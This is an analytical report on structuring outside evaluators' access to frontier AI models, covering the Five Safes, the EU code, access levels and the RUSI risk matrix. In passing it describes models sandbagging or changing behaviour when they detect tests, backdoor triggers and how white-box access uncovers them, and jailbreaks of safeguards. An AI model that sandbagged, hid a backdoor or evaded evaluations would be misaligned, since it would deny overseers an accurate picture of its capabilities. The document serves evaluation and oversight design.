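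Logging is more complicated for model access than for data access. A secure data centre can watch everything its researchers do, and few of them object, but an evaluation team has good reason to. If the developer keeps the test questions, they may end up in the training data for its next model, and a high score would then show only that the model had seen the questions. The EU code forbids developers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of test runs without the evaluators' permission. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI do not retain this material, and OpenAI offers the same on request where technically feasible.

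The developer can still record who connected, when, to which version, and how many questions they sent. These records would reveal a stolen password but not a virologist who wanted an answer for her own purposes. A full transcript might not reveal her either, because her job is to ask the model for dangerous help, so misuse and testing can look the same word for word. Giving up the transcripts therefore reduces the developer's security less than one might expect.

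However, it leaves the team with the only copy of the answers, some of which may be usable instructions for making a weapon, so the team's own computers also need protection. OpenAI has said it will give outside testers recommended security controls for higher-risk evaluations.

Usage limits can also undermine the test. Google DeepMind gives outside evaluators higher quotas than it gives customers, but still caps their use. To test for a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 attempts, the team needs about 30,000 attempts, or 1,500 on each of its 20 working days. A cap of 1,000 a day would allow only 20,000 in that time.

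The worst failures of the setting are theft of the weights and the leak of a hazardous transcript, because the developer cannot undo either. If an outsider gets into the team's account, the developer can close it within minutes, but the intruder keeps whatever they have already read.

### Data

In this evaluation, the equivalent of the confidential data could be the weights, the version of the model that the developer offers, or the team's test questions. The choice matters because data is the dimension a custodian normally adjusts last, by reducing the detail.

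The weights are the developer's most valuable secret, but they fall under the settings question rather than the data question, because their protection depends on where they are and who can reach them. The evaluation team never receives them, and the developer cannot remove sensitive details from them for one evaluation in the way that a statistician deletes a postcode. The US Census Bureau handles its confidential file similarly, keeping the file to itself while it runs researchers' code.

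The model version offered fits the dimension better. Developers often have several versions of a model and can choose which one a user gets, much as a statistical office chooses between a public file and a detailed one. By default, OpenAI gives outside testers a version it intends to release. If the evaluation requires it, they may get a helpful-only version, which OpenAI has trained to answer any request, even a harmful one. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers both the version OpenAI expected to launch and a "railfree" one, another name for helpful-only. Anthropic has released a single model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, blocks tasks in high-risk fields such as biology, while Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and goes only to a few trusted partners.

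To see how much the version matters, suppose that the team asks 100 hazardous questions, with these invented results:

| Version tested | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Planned release, filters on | 8 |
| Planned release, filters off | 31 |
| Helpful-only, filters off | 79 |

Refusal training accounts for the drop from 79 to 31, and the filters for the drop from 31 to 8. A team that tested only the planned release would report that the model could do little in dangerous biology. Even 79 may be too low, because a model that detects a test may underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. OpenAI has let some outside testers read the model's chain of thought, the working text it produces before an answer, partly to look for sandbagging.

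Anthropic similarly tested two versions of Claude Opus 5 to assess whether it could run influence operations. The helpful-only version fell well short of the ability needed to run one autonomously, and the fully trained version refused. The helpful-only result is more reassuring because it does not depend on refusals that somebody might get around.

The team's test questions are also sensitive. From a good question about altering a virus and its marking scheme, a reader could learn which steps matter. But the team sends these questions to the developer, so the team is their custodian and has to decide whether the developer may see them, for what purpose and where it may keep them. Bailie and Gong noticed that a Five Safes assessment takes the sender of the data for granted. An evaluation has two senders, and one assessment cannot sensibly cover both, so it would be clearer for the team to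 make a second assessment for its questions.

For the first assessment, "data" is best understood as the version of the model that the team receives. The developer gets this dimension wrong if it supplies a more dangerous version than the question requires, or one so restricted that the test misses a real danger. It can also go wrong by supplying the right version and then changing the model before release. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much during a 20-day evaluation that the results no longer describe the released model.

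### Outputs

An AI engineer will probably take "safe outputs" to mean the model's answers. A statistician will think of the published findings, and the developer's lawyers will think of trade secrets. Answers, findings and trade secrets each need different controls.

Developers normally use refusal training and filters to keep a model's answers harmless. In this evaluation the harmful answers are the evidence, so filtering them out would ruin the test. These answers have not left the controlled environment yet, because they have only passed from the model to the team. In Five Safes terms, they are part of the material the team receives, and controls on people and settings have to stop them from going further.

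The findings correspond to an economist's tables. They go to the developer, perhaps to a government, and in some form to the public, and someone needs to check that they will not help anyone do harm. Charnock and colleagues discuss this problem for developers' own test reports, which can contain details of specific pathogens or weaknesses in the safeguards. They suggest cutting details that the results do not depend on, sending the riskiest reports only to evaluators with strong security, and using confidentiality agreements. The team in the example could write a full report for the developer and a government agency, and a shorter one for everyone else.

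The developer's own concern is trade secrets, which even technical details can reveal. For example, an outsider can use a model's token probabilities to estimate its size. OpenAI's published contract terms go much further than protecting such details, treating unreleased models and everything that comes out of them as confidential, including the evaluator's own work. They also require written approval before publication, so the team's entire result would be secret until the developer agreed to release it. According to the Future of Life Institute, evaluators can test OpenAI's models independently after release and publish without asking.

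The same developer may review a draft for both hazards and trade secrets. It might cut a sentence because it would help a terrorist, help a competitor or embarrass the developer, and readers cannot tell which reason applied. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a newsletter post by thezvi, quotes better terms from an agreement that OpenAI signed in November 2026 with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. OpenAI may ask for cuts to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. A developer could also label each cut as a hazard or a secret, and let an independent biologist check those labelled as hazards.

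That biologist would have a harder job than a statistical output checker. Suppose the draft of the public report contains these four sentences:

- The helpful-only version answered 79 of the 100 questions correctly.
- The version was most useful for working out why an experiment had failed.
- The version explained why one method of growing a particular virus kept failing.
- The method was failing because of a named fault, which the report describes.

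Most reviewers would allow the score and cut the named fault. They would probably disagree about the two sentences in between, and there is no settled rule to help them. An output checker can compare a count with a threshold, but there is no comparable unit for how much a sentence would help somebody make a weapon.

Statistical checkers use judgement too, but they start from a numerical rule and argue about exceptions to it. Someone reviewing a biological finding has no such rule to start from, so she must rely on argument alone, and she also needs to know the biology. The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessors are particularly useful in specialised or classified fields, where developers may lack expertise. A developer that hires an outside team because it lacks expertise may be poorly qualified to judge which of the team's findings are hazardous.

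Reports that are harmless separately can also be hazardous in combination. One might reveal which dangerous task the model does best, and another team's report might describe a way around the model's filter. This resembles disclosure by differencing in statistical tables.

### Why the model cannot be the residual

Data can be the residual in a survey release because the statistical office can remove more detail to deal with any remaining risk. The developer in the example cannot do the same, because the team is testing what the model can do without safeguards and needs the version with the fewest. If the developer is still uneasy after settling everything else, restoring the safeguards would make the model safer to hand over but would defeat the purpose of the test.

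Some studies of survey data also need full detail, so it is worth asking whether this is really a different problem. The difference lies in what happens to the answer. If a statistician rounds every income to the nearest thousand pounds, the average becomes slightly less precise, but it is about as likely to come out too high as too low. Safeguards push the result of a capability test in one direction. Let c be the share of hazardous questions that the model can answer, and b the share of those answers that the safeguards block. Then:

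measured score = c × (1 − b)

In the invented results, c is 79% and the full safeguards block about 90% of the correct answers, which gives a score of 8%. The team would not know b, and a score of 8% is compatible with any value of c from 8% to 100%. A low score on the safeguarded version is therefore almost no evidence that the underlying model is harmless. A high score would show that the model is harmful, since the public would get dangerous help even with every safeguard in place. The team might reasonably start with the safeguarded version, but it can stop there only if the score is high.

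The developer can lower the risk a little by lifting the safeguards on biology and keeping those on hacking, much as OpenAI turned off the biological filter for SecureBio. This prevents some misuse, but not in biology, the field under test. The team can also ask about harmless stand-ins, such as a microbe that cannot infect people. The answers are then safer to handle, but the team has to assume that the model would do equally well with a dangerous microbe.

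A more radical solution is for the team to write the tests and the developer to run them, as the Census Bureau does with researchers' code. OpenAI came close to this with gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish. The company's staff tried to train the model to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user could achieve. Since few outsiders have the equipment and skills for this, OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead of repeating the work. The assessors recommended changes, and OpenAI recorded which ones it adopted and why it rejected the others. Under this arrangement, almost nobody outside the company needs access to the dangerous version. But outsiders have to trust the developer to run the tests properly, and if they wrote the tests, they also have to give the developer their questions.

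Developers can reduce the hazardous information in a model much earlier, by leaving hazardous texts out of its training data. This is the closest thing to anonymisation, and it would protect the public even from someone who stole the weights. But the change cannot be made at the last minute for one evaluator, because it affects the model for everybody. Checking that it had worked would also, again, require a version without safeguards.

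The five questions are still suitable, because Green and Ritchie already accept that the level of detail is sometimes fixed and that the other dimensions must then adapt. Only their order has to change. The developer should decide on the version straight after the project, because the project largely determines the version, and then strengthen the controls on people, settings and outputs until the remaining risk is acceptable.

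If no combination of controls is good enough, the developer can refuse the project. Turning down an economist leaves a statistical office's records as safe as they were, but if a developer turns down the evaluation team and releases the model anyway, millions of people get a model whose dangers no outsider has measured. The developer has to weigh that against the risk of letting six vetted people and some volunteers use an unguarded version for four weeks.

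### Four access arrangements compared

The documented ways of giving outsiders access apply controls on different dimensions. The most open way is to publish the weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in August 2025. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, notes that this meant OpenAI could no longer enforce safeguards or withdraw access. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* describes the safeguards on open models as trivial to remove and says the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported no safety tests for its open model v3.2.

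White-box work on the developer's premises is the least established. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model, though the Future of Life Institute's *Providing Deep Model Access to Safety Researchers* records that Anthropic gave one outside researcher employee-level access, which may have included some white-box access. The nearest example since then is OpenAI's "embedded assessors", announced in November 2026. These are outside organisations that examine OpenAI's models and systems from within. One of them, Goodfire, will analyse model internals, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. The first assessments concern whether models behave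 as their developers intend, so they are only a rough guide to a biology test.

The table below is the author's own. Its levels are judgements on the framework's scale from none to very high, and each cell gives a practice from 2025–26 that supports the rating. "Data" means the version of the model, so high control there means strong safeguards. "Outputs" means the published findings.

| | Public interface | Vetted interface, safeguards reduced | On-site white-box work | Openly released weights |
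|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | Low: standard usage policies apply even to researchers with free credit, per the Future of Life Institute | High: OpenAI provides helpful-only models only where an evaluation needs them | High: OpenAI agrees a scope with each assessor, per thezvi | None: the gpt-oss licence lets anyone use and change the model, per Weedon |
| People | Low: OpenAI flags some users as potentially high-risk | High: Anthropic limits Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners | Very high: OpenAI often approves individual team members, per Mother Jones | None: anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, per the Future of Life Institute |
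| Settings | Medium: developers can monitor and ban users, per Transformer | Medium: SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for eight days, through an interface | Very high: OpenAI isolates its strongest models and encrypts saved copies | None: OpenAI cannot withdraw access to gpt-oss, per Weedon |
| Data | High: Anthropic's Fable 5 blocks tasks in high-risk fields | Low: SecureBio tested a helpful-only GPT-5.6 Sol | Very low: Goodfire will analyse model internals, per thezvi | Low: users can easily remove the safeguards, per Transformer |
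| Outputs | None: evaluators can publish independent tests of OpenAI's released models, per the Future of Life Institute | High: OpenAI must approve publications about unreleased models | High: OpenAI can ask Apollo to cut confidential details, per thezvi | None: OpenAI invited the public to look for flaws in gpt-oss, per Weedon |

The hypothetical team would work under the second arrangement. The weak point of this arrangement is the setting, which is hardly stricter than an ordinary customer's even though the model is far more dangerous. Because so little content is logged, the developer depends heavily on having chosen the right people. The developer could strengthen the setting without harming the test by running the uplift trial in a supervised room, on computers that cannot save or send the model's answers. This would also reduce the risk from the volunteers, whom the developer can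 vet only lightly.

With open weights, as with open data, the custodian has no control over projects, people or settings. Anonymisation makes up for this in open data, but open weights have no equivalent. If users can remove the safeguards, the public is protected only to the extent that the model lacks dangerous abilities. A developer that plans to publish weights therefore has the strongest reason to let a vetted team test the least safeguarded version beforehand, because anyone who downloads the model will be able to produce such a version.

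## Two proposals of 2026 for outside evaluators: access levels and a risk matrix

Two proposals from 2026 address outside evaluators' access to AI models, and neither builds on the Five Safes. In January, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access to give developers, evaluators and regulators a common vocabulary. In May, a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published a matrix of the security risks of each kind of access.

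Both proposals draw on *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, a 2023 study by Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager of what access researchers need. Its taxonomy covers sampling from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals and modifying them. In 2023, the choice between these kinds of access depended mostly on what researchers would find useful, but an EU code has since made it depend on what developers have agreed to provide.

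### What the EU code requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and developers can follow a voluntary code to help show that they comply. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. A developer that signs must have qualified outside evaluators test a model unless the model is no riskier than one already judged acceptable, or the developer searched early and failed to find anyone qualified.

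Under the code, the evaluators must get "adequate access to the model". This includes, "as appropriate", the chain of thought, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer). They must also get time, computing power, engineering support, and information such as earlier test results, relevant training data and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's first message). The developer may consider security risks when deciding how deep the access should go.

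The code's glossary does not define "adequate". It defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose", and lets a developer meet that test in any of three ways:

- best practice, meaning the methods that developers accept as the best available
- the state of the art, meaning the leading edge of research, governance and technology, which is ahead of best practice
- more innovative methods that go beyond the state of the art

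A developer cannot tell from this whether an evaluator should see, for example, the model's token probabilities. Best practice also depends on what developers accept, so the standard could stay low if they all gave evaluators very little access. The code's preamble partly guards against this by stating that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

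### The three access levels

Charnock and colleagues try to make the requirement specific. They distinguish what an evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells her about it, and how long she has. They then combine the three into Access Levels 1 to 3 (AL1 to AL3), which they match to best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods.

In the table below, a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. Logits are the raw scores from which a model computes its token probabilities, and log-probabilities are the logarithms of those probabilities. A loss function is the formula that training tries to minimise, so an evaluator who writes her own can choose what the model learns to do.

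| | AL1: black-box | AL2: grey-box, adds | AL3: white-box, adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Questions and answers; checkpoints; helpful-only versions; chain of thought; switching filters on and off | Fine-tuning without filters; control over how the model picks tokens; log-probabilities; the filters' responses | Full access to activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with a custom loss function; full access to the filters |
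| Training data | Excluded topics and sources; hazardous topics included; subjects of fine-tuning and safety training; the specification of intended behaviour | Nothing more | Detailed contents of the datasets; how staff selected the data |
| Deployment | System prompt; the model's tools and permissions | Connections to tools and data; settings used when the model runs | Design of the software that lets the model act as an agent |
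| Developer's own tests | Statements about the results, including conflicting ones | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts; analysis of how well the safeguards work |
| Safeguards | List of safeguards; design and performance of the filters | Nothing more | Filter thresholds; safety training data; rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |

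AL1 offers far more access than ordinary customers get, since they cannot switch off the filters or use a helpful-only version. It also offers more than some evaluators have had. SecureBio had six working days with GPT-5.5, and outside evaluators had a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both periods would be too short to meet AL1.

The levels are named for providing "minimal", "substantial" and "comprehensive" information, but their contents don't follow this progression consistently. AL1 already includes the design and performance of the filters, which Charnock and colleagues elsewhere class as substantial information. AL2 adds nothing about training data, because no developer appears to have told evaluators more about it than AL1 requires. AL1 and AL2 also have the same minimum time, although the paper describes AL1 as leaving too little time to design new tests.

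These irregularities arise because the lower two levels partly describe access that developers have already given to someone. The precedents for AL2 come from several companies and years. Developers gave some of the detailed information about filters to government institutes in Britain and the United States, and a private evaluator may find it hard to get the same information. The paper names no single evaluation that had everything in AL2, though it describes the level as "clearly within reach" for developers today.

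It is doubtful that AL1 satisfies the code for a model with new capabilities. Charnock and colleagues call AL1 the minimum, and they warn that meeting best practice or even the state of the art may not be enough to comply. But the code also calls for evaluators to match the skill of people who might misuse the model, and gives fine-tuning, which AL1 does not include, as an example of how to draw out a model's abilities. Together with the preamble, these provisions suggest that AL2 should be the normal requirement.

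The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for the largest jumps or when the release decision depends on the results. This is difficult because someone has to judge the size of the jump before the evaluator has tested the model. Quick internal tests can help, but a model with abilities that those tests miss will probably get the shallow evaluation that is least likely to find them.

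### What deeper access adds to a test

Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access to reduce both missed dangers and false alarms. The simplest gain is in precision. Imagine a test of 100 multiple-choice questions, where the model gives the correct option a 70% chance on half of the questions and a 30% chance on the other half. With black-box access, the evaluator sees one answer to each question, which is either right or wrong. With log-probabilities, she sees the 70% or 30% directly. If p is the chance of a correct answer and n is the number of questions, then:

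variance of the score = [variance of p between questions + average of p(1 − p)] / n

The second term in the brackets is the noise from seeing only one answer per question, and log-probabilities remove it. Here the two terms are 0.04 and 0.21, so the 95% margin of error falls from about 10 percentage points to about 4. Without log-probabilities, the evaluator would need 625 questions to reach the same margin. She could also ask each of the 100 questions 20 times, for a margin of about 4.5 points. The method works best when the model answers immediately. If it reasons at length first, the probability of its final answer depends on the reasoning it produced that time.

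Deeper access can therefore partly compensate for a short evaluation, and Charnock and colleagues recommend it to developers who cannot offer a longer one. They add that extra information is less useful when the evaluation is very short, because evaluators don't have time to read it.

Some problems are very hard to find without white-box access, however much time the evaluator has. One is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible sequences, too many to try. An evaluator who can see and change the model's activations does not have to guess the trigger. She can alter the activations to see whether an unexpected behaviour emerges, or look for internal patterns associated with lying, though these methods may still fail.

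Most of the evidence for white-box methods comes from models with published weights. The benefit for the most capable closed models is therefore inferred, which is reasonable because they work in broadly the same way as open ones.

### Safeguards for deeper access

The developer's risks also grow with access. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model and probes its filters gains a record of what defeats those filters, which would be valuable to a criminal. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Confidentiality agreements can do little to prevent this, because people cannot forget what they have learned.

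Besides the staff screening and expiring accounts described earlier, the paper recommends interfaces that allow some white-box work while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Encrypted file transfer and audit trails would protect documents, and agreed rules of engagement would define what the evaluator may do. These measures take up the developer's staff time, so the paper suggests appointing one person to coordinate the evaluation and using standard terms instead of negotiating each contract separately.

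Another option is a secure enclave, hardware-isolated computing that keeps code and data hidden even from the machine's operator. In principle, the evaluator could run her questions on the developer's model without either side seeing the other's private material. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that such tools are not yet efficient enough for large computations, and that enclaves still need all parties to be online at the same time.

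They conclude that developers can probably manage the risks, largely because other industries manage similar ones. The comparison is convincing for trade secrets but less so for hazardous capabilities, because an evaluator who misuses a model could get help growing a virus, a risk that doesn't arise when an auditor misuses a bank's files.

### The RUSI taskforce and its threats

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) starts from the security risks. It draws on three online workshops between October and December 2025, and on contact with 39 experts in all. According to RUSI's project page, *Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce*, Google sponsored the work, and the taskforce's members came from Google, evaluation organisations, security companies and policy bodies. The report covers closed models before and after release, but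 not open models or access by regulators or law enforcement.

It identifies seven categories of risk:

- Model theft: someone copies the weights, or trains an imitation on the model's answers, which is called distillation.
- Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about the training process to build a similar model.
- Model manipulation: someone alters the model itself, for example by inserting a backdoor.
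- Jailbreak or safety bypass: someone gets round the safeguards without changing the model.
- Accidental exposure: sensitive material gets out through a mistake.
- Credential compromise: an intruder obtains an evaluator's password or access key.
- Access persistence: an account still works after the evaluation has ended.

An eighth heading, weaponisation, covers the real-world harm that could follow. Most of the report's examples do not involve evaluators. In the closest one, Meta released its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on a public file-sharing network. Meta had vetted the recipients but could not control where their copies went.

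Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that developers disclose few incidents. They concentrate on deliberate attacks and human error rather than misbehaviour by the model itself. An access plan based only on their categories would therefore pay little attention to what a model might do while it is being evaluated.

### Working through the matrix

The Access–Risk Matrix has a row for each of eight kinds of access and a column for each of the eight headings. A "high" rating means that the access is a primary mechanism for the threat and that an attack would be significantly harder without it. "Medium" means that the access helps but is not the main mechanism, and "low" means that it contributes only indirectly. The table below shows four of the eight kinds of access, with the matrix's rows and columns swapped.

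| | Questions and answers | Reading the internals | Changing the internals | Evaluation data and results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium | Not applicable |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | Not applicable | Medium |
| Model manipulation | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
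| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Medium | Not applicable | High | Not applicable |

The matrix rates model theft through questions and answers as medium. The biology team in the earlier example can only query the model, so nobody can copy the weights through its account. But a dishonest team member, or an intruder with a stolen password, could send a very large number of questions, save the answers and use them to train an imitation of the model.

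The developer then consults a separate table of controls. Against model theft, Hurel and colleagues suggest watermarking model outputs, limiting access to the scope of the evaluation, screening staff, and reviewing logs of each session. The contract would protect the developer's intellectual property and require the team to destroy its data afterwards.

A rating of "high" instead of "medium" would also be defensible under the report's own definition. Distillation requires the model's answers, and before release the evaluator's account may be the only way for an outsider to get them. Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings as indicative and expect users to change them to suit the case.

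The ratings describe how much a kind of access would help an attacker, not how likely an attack is, so a cell has the same rating for six vetted specialists as for six strangers. A developer who read "high" as "likely" would refuse access that carries little danger.

Some of the suggested controls also conflict with the evaluation. Reviewing session logs could breach the EU code's protection for the evaluation team's questions. Counting queries would be less intrusive, but a team that needs 30,000 attempts to catch a rare behaviour could look like someone harvesting answers, and a tight limit would block the evaluation as well as the harvesting. The two sides could agree beforehand on the expected number of queries and investigate only large departures.

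### Monitoring access and ending it

Hurel and colleagues conclude from the matrix that every kind of access carries some risk and that changing a model's internals carries the most. They also find that stolen credentials and accounts left open too long make other threats worse at every access level. They therefore treat managing credentials and withdrawing access as core protections for every evaluation.

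One of their examples shows how attackers can use stolen credentials to bypass other controls. In August 2025, Google's security researchers reported that attackers had stolen login tokens from a chatbot made by Salesloft. Customers had connected the chatbot to their Salesforce accounts, so the attackers could use the tokens to copy large amounts of customer data. An evaluator's access key could be a similar weak point, because a developer's servers would treat anyone who held it as the evaluator.

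The report recommends hardware security keys, monitoring for unusual activity, and a duty to report breaches. Accounts should expire automatically, and staff should check for dormant ones and follow a checklist when an evaluation ends. The matrix describes access to the computing infrastructure as the hardest kind to detect and revoke. The developer is responsible for all the technical controls and shares responsibility with the evaluator for nearly all the procedural and contractual ones. No control is the evaluator's responsibility alone, even though she may hold the only transcripts of a model's dangerous answers.

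Automatic expiry is sensible, but it can conflict with a recommendation by Charnock and colleagues, who want evaluators to keep access to the same version of a model after newer ones replace it, so that others can repeat the tests. One solution is to close every account on time and let evaluators apply for new ones to repeat a test on an archived version.

### Uptake of the access levels

Hurel and colleagues adopted the access levels early, using AL1 to AL3 throughout the RUSI report and suggesting them as a possible shared standard, but they changed some of the contents. An evaluator can read the raw chain of thought and the system prompt at AL1 in the original scheme, but needs AL2 for both in the RUSI version. RUSI's AL3 also includes full access to the weights, which the original list does not mention. A developer and an evaluator could therefore agree on "AL1" and later discover that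 they meant different things, which is the confusion the labels were supposed to prevent. Until one version becomes standard, a contract should list the actual permissions.

RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reports that participants at a RUSI event on 12 May 2026 said ordinary access through an interface was no longer enough for the most advanced models. One reason was that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour, so evaluators may need to see the raw chain of thought and the model's internal representations. The participants had no shared working definition of access, and they thought a common framework was needed more urgently than a definitive set of regulations.

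### The two proposals under the five safes

The table below sorts the main elements of both proposals by dimension. As in the earlier example, "data" means the model as the evaluator receives it, including how much of its internals she can see.

| | Access levels | Risk matrix and controls |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Deeper access for larger jumps in capability | Access limited to the scope of the evaluation |
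| People | Screening; confidentiality agreements | Screening; security training; a check of the evaluator's own security |
| Settings | Controlled interfaces; enclaves; audit trails; expiring accounts | Enclaves; systems that block exports; security keys; session logs; expiring accounts |
| Data | Model access at each level | Access to answers and internals |
| Outputs | No terms for publishing findings | Agreed procedures for disclosing flaws and dangerous capabilities |
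| No clear place | Information about the model; time | Information about training, tests and infrastructure |

Both proposals are most detailed on settings and data. The Five Safes would add a proper question about the project. The matrix gives questions and answers a "high" rating for jailbreaks, but some evaluators are there to find jailbreaks. Whether a jailbreak is an attack or part of the evaluator's job depends on the agreed purpose, which the matrix has no column for. The access levels have a similar gap, because two evaluators with AL2 access could be studying completely different dangers. A project review would also cover which decision the results will inform. The EU code addresses this from the developer's side, by requiring developers to report whether and how outside evaluators influenced the decision to proceed.

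The framework would also add a question about the release of findings. Hurel and colleagues want evaluators to tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within an agreed number of hours, but they do not say who should check a public report for hazards or what the developer may cut from it. Under the code's rules on disclosing vulnerabilities, a developer may not delay publication by more than 30 working days after learning of the findings, except in exceptional cases. But Samwald and colleagues place this limit in the measure on models already on the market, so it does not clearly protect a team that tests a model before release.

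Information about the model fits the framework poorly. An economist who receives survey records usually also gets notes explaining each variable, and these are seldom secret. For an AI model, the notes may be more sensitive than the access they explain, since a list of filter thresholds could help an attacker more than a month of ordinary queries. The developer could treat such documents as a second set of confidential data and apply the five questions to them separately. That would address the risk of a leak, but the developer could not learn from the five questions that the evaluator needs the documents.

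The same problem is more serious with time. When a custodian uses an end date as a control, shorter access is safer. But an evaluator needs a minimum period, because a test that is too short may miss a danger and still reassure people. Someone could ask under "projects" whether the team can answer its question in the days available, but the framework does not prompt this. Its scales measure how tightly the custodian controls access, so a developer could score "very high" on all five while giving the evaluator too little time to find anything.

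## The developer as gatekeeper, and an evaluation in which both sides kept secrets

Under the Five Safes, the custodian decides whether a project is proper ("safe projects") and whether the researchers are suitable ("safe people"). When the custodian is an AI developer, the researchers it vets want to study its own product, and sometimes its conduct. If an evaluation team shows that a model helps people grow viruses, the developer may have to delay a profitable release. A statistical office, which vets researchers who want to study the public, loses nothing when an economist uses its records to show that wages in one region have fallen. A developer can therefore use its power of approval to block criticism of itself.

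The contrast is not absolute, since an economist may find errors in the office's own survey. But a statistical office doesn't depend on selling its records for income, and in a democracy it acts under a mandate from an elected body. Bailie and Gong reason from that mandate that the office has a duty both to limit disclosure and to supply data for the public good, so its risk assessment is also a check on whether it is doing its duty. This reasoning does not carry over to a company, because a developer has a duty to give access only as far as a law or a code such as the EU's requires, and the risks it weighs include bad publicity.

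Bailie and Gong compare the Five Safes with contextual integrity, a privacy theory in which the sender is one of five parameters of an information flow. Changing only the sender can therefore make an acceptable flow unacceptable. A Five Safes assessment assumes a single custodian that both sends the information and carries out the assessment. This assumption already doesn't fully fit official statistics, because statistical offices often pass on records that other government agencies collected. It fits even less well when the organization carrying out the assessment is also the subject of the study.

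A developer's control over who evaluates its models matters even when the developer acts in good faith. It can reject a proposal because the scope is too broad or the team lacks experience. Either reason may be sound, but outsiders can't tell whether it was the real one. Choosing between two good teams also affects how many flaws are reported. Suppose, with invented figures, that strict evaluators report a serious flaw in 60% of the models they test and lenient ones in 20%, and that the two kinds are equally common. Random assignment would give 40% of models a critical report. If developers picked a lenient evaluator three times in four, only 30% would get one, even though every report was honest.

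Ritchie and Tava, in *‘Five Safes’ or ‘One Plus Four Safes’?*, give a reason to worry more about projects than about the other dimensions. They argue that a project's purpose comes first because it settles the conceptual questions: whether the work is lawful, who decides what is in the public interest, and whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The controls on people, settings and outputs then put those decisions into practice, and data is the residual. If they are right, whoever approves the project has made the most important decision, and the remaining ones are largely administrative.

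Ritchie and Tava also warn against making the data holder the only arbiter. Refusing to share may do the holder no harm while harming everyone who would have benefited. Conversely, a large public gain may justify some damage to the holder's reputation. They were writing about data, but a critical evaluation of an AI model can also damage its developer's reputation while benefiting the public. They admit that nobody has a good way to calculate the public benefit, so the decision would still be hard if someone else made it, but the holder's self-interest would no longer be a reason to refuse.

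### Developers' control over access

*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, is the most detailed survey of developers' control over access, though it is now two years old. It examines OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection, and describes them as gatekeepers who can favour research that suits their own priorities or threatens them less commercially. Some companies invited outsiders to test models before release, mostly on risks the companies already cared about. Researchers who tested models without an invitation could lose their accounts for breaking the terms of service, and few developers had an adequate appeals process. These findings show that developers were able to keep critics out, but do not establish that they did so.

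Rejected researchers also had no published standard to appeal to. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, call the procedures for deciding access "ad hoc, opaque" and short of evidence. For example, OpenAI's safety framework at the time provided for restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for who counted as one. Kembery and Reed want each developer to publish a table of user groups and kinds of access, and to commit in advance to the conditions for granting or withdrawing each kind of access for each group. The developer would still decide, but outsiders could see when it departed from its own rules.

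Commercial incentives could lead a developer to give customers too much access and critics too little. Kembery and Reed point out that wider access may bring in more paying customers even when it also helps criminals. In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (2024), Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson add that responsible access may conflict with a company's duties to its shareholders, and that too little access delays safety research.

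### The embedded evaluators of 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. According to thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same. Both companies have also promised, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

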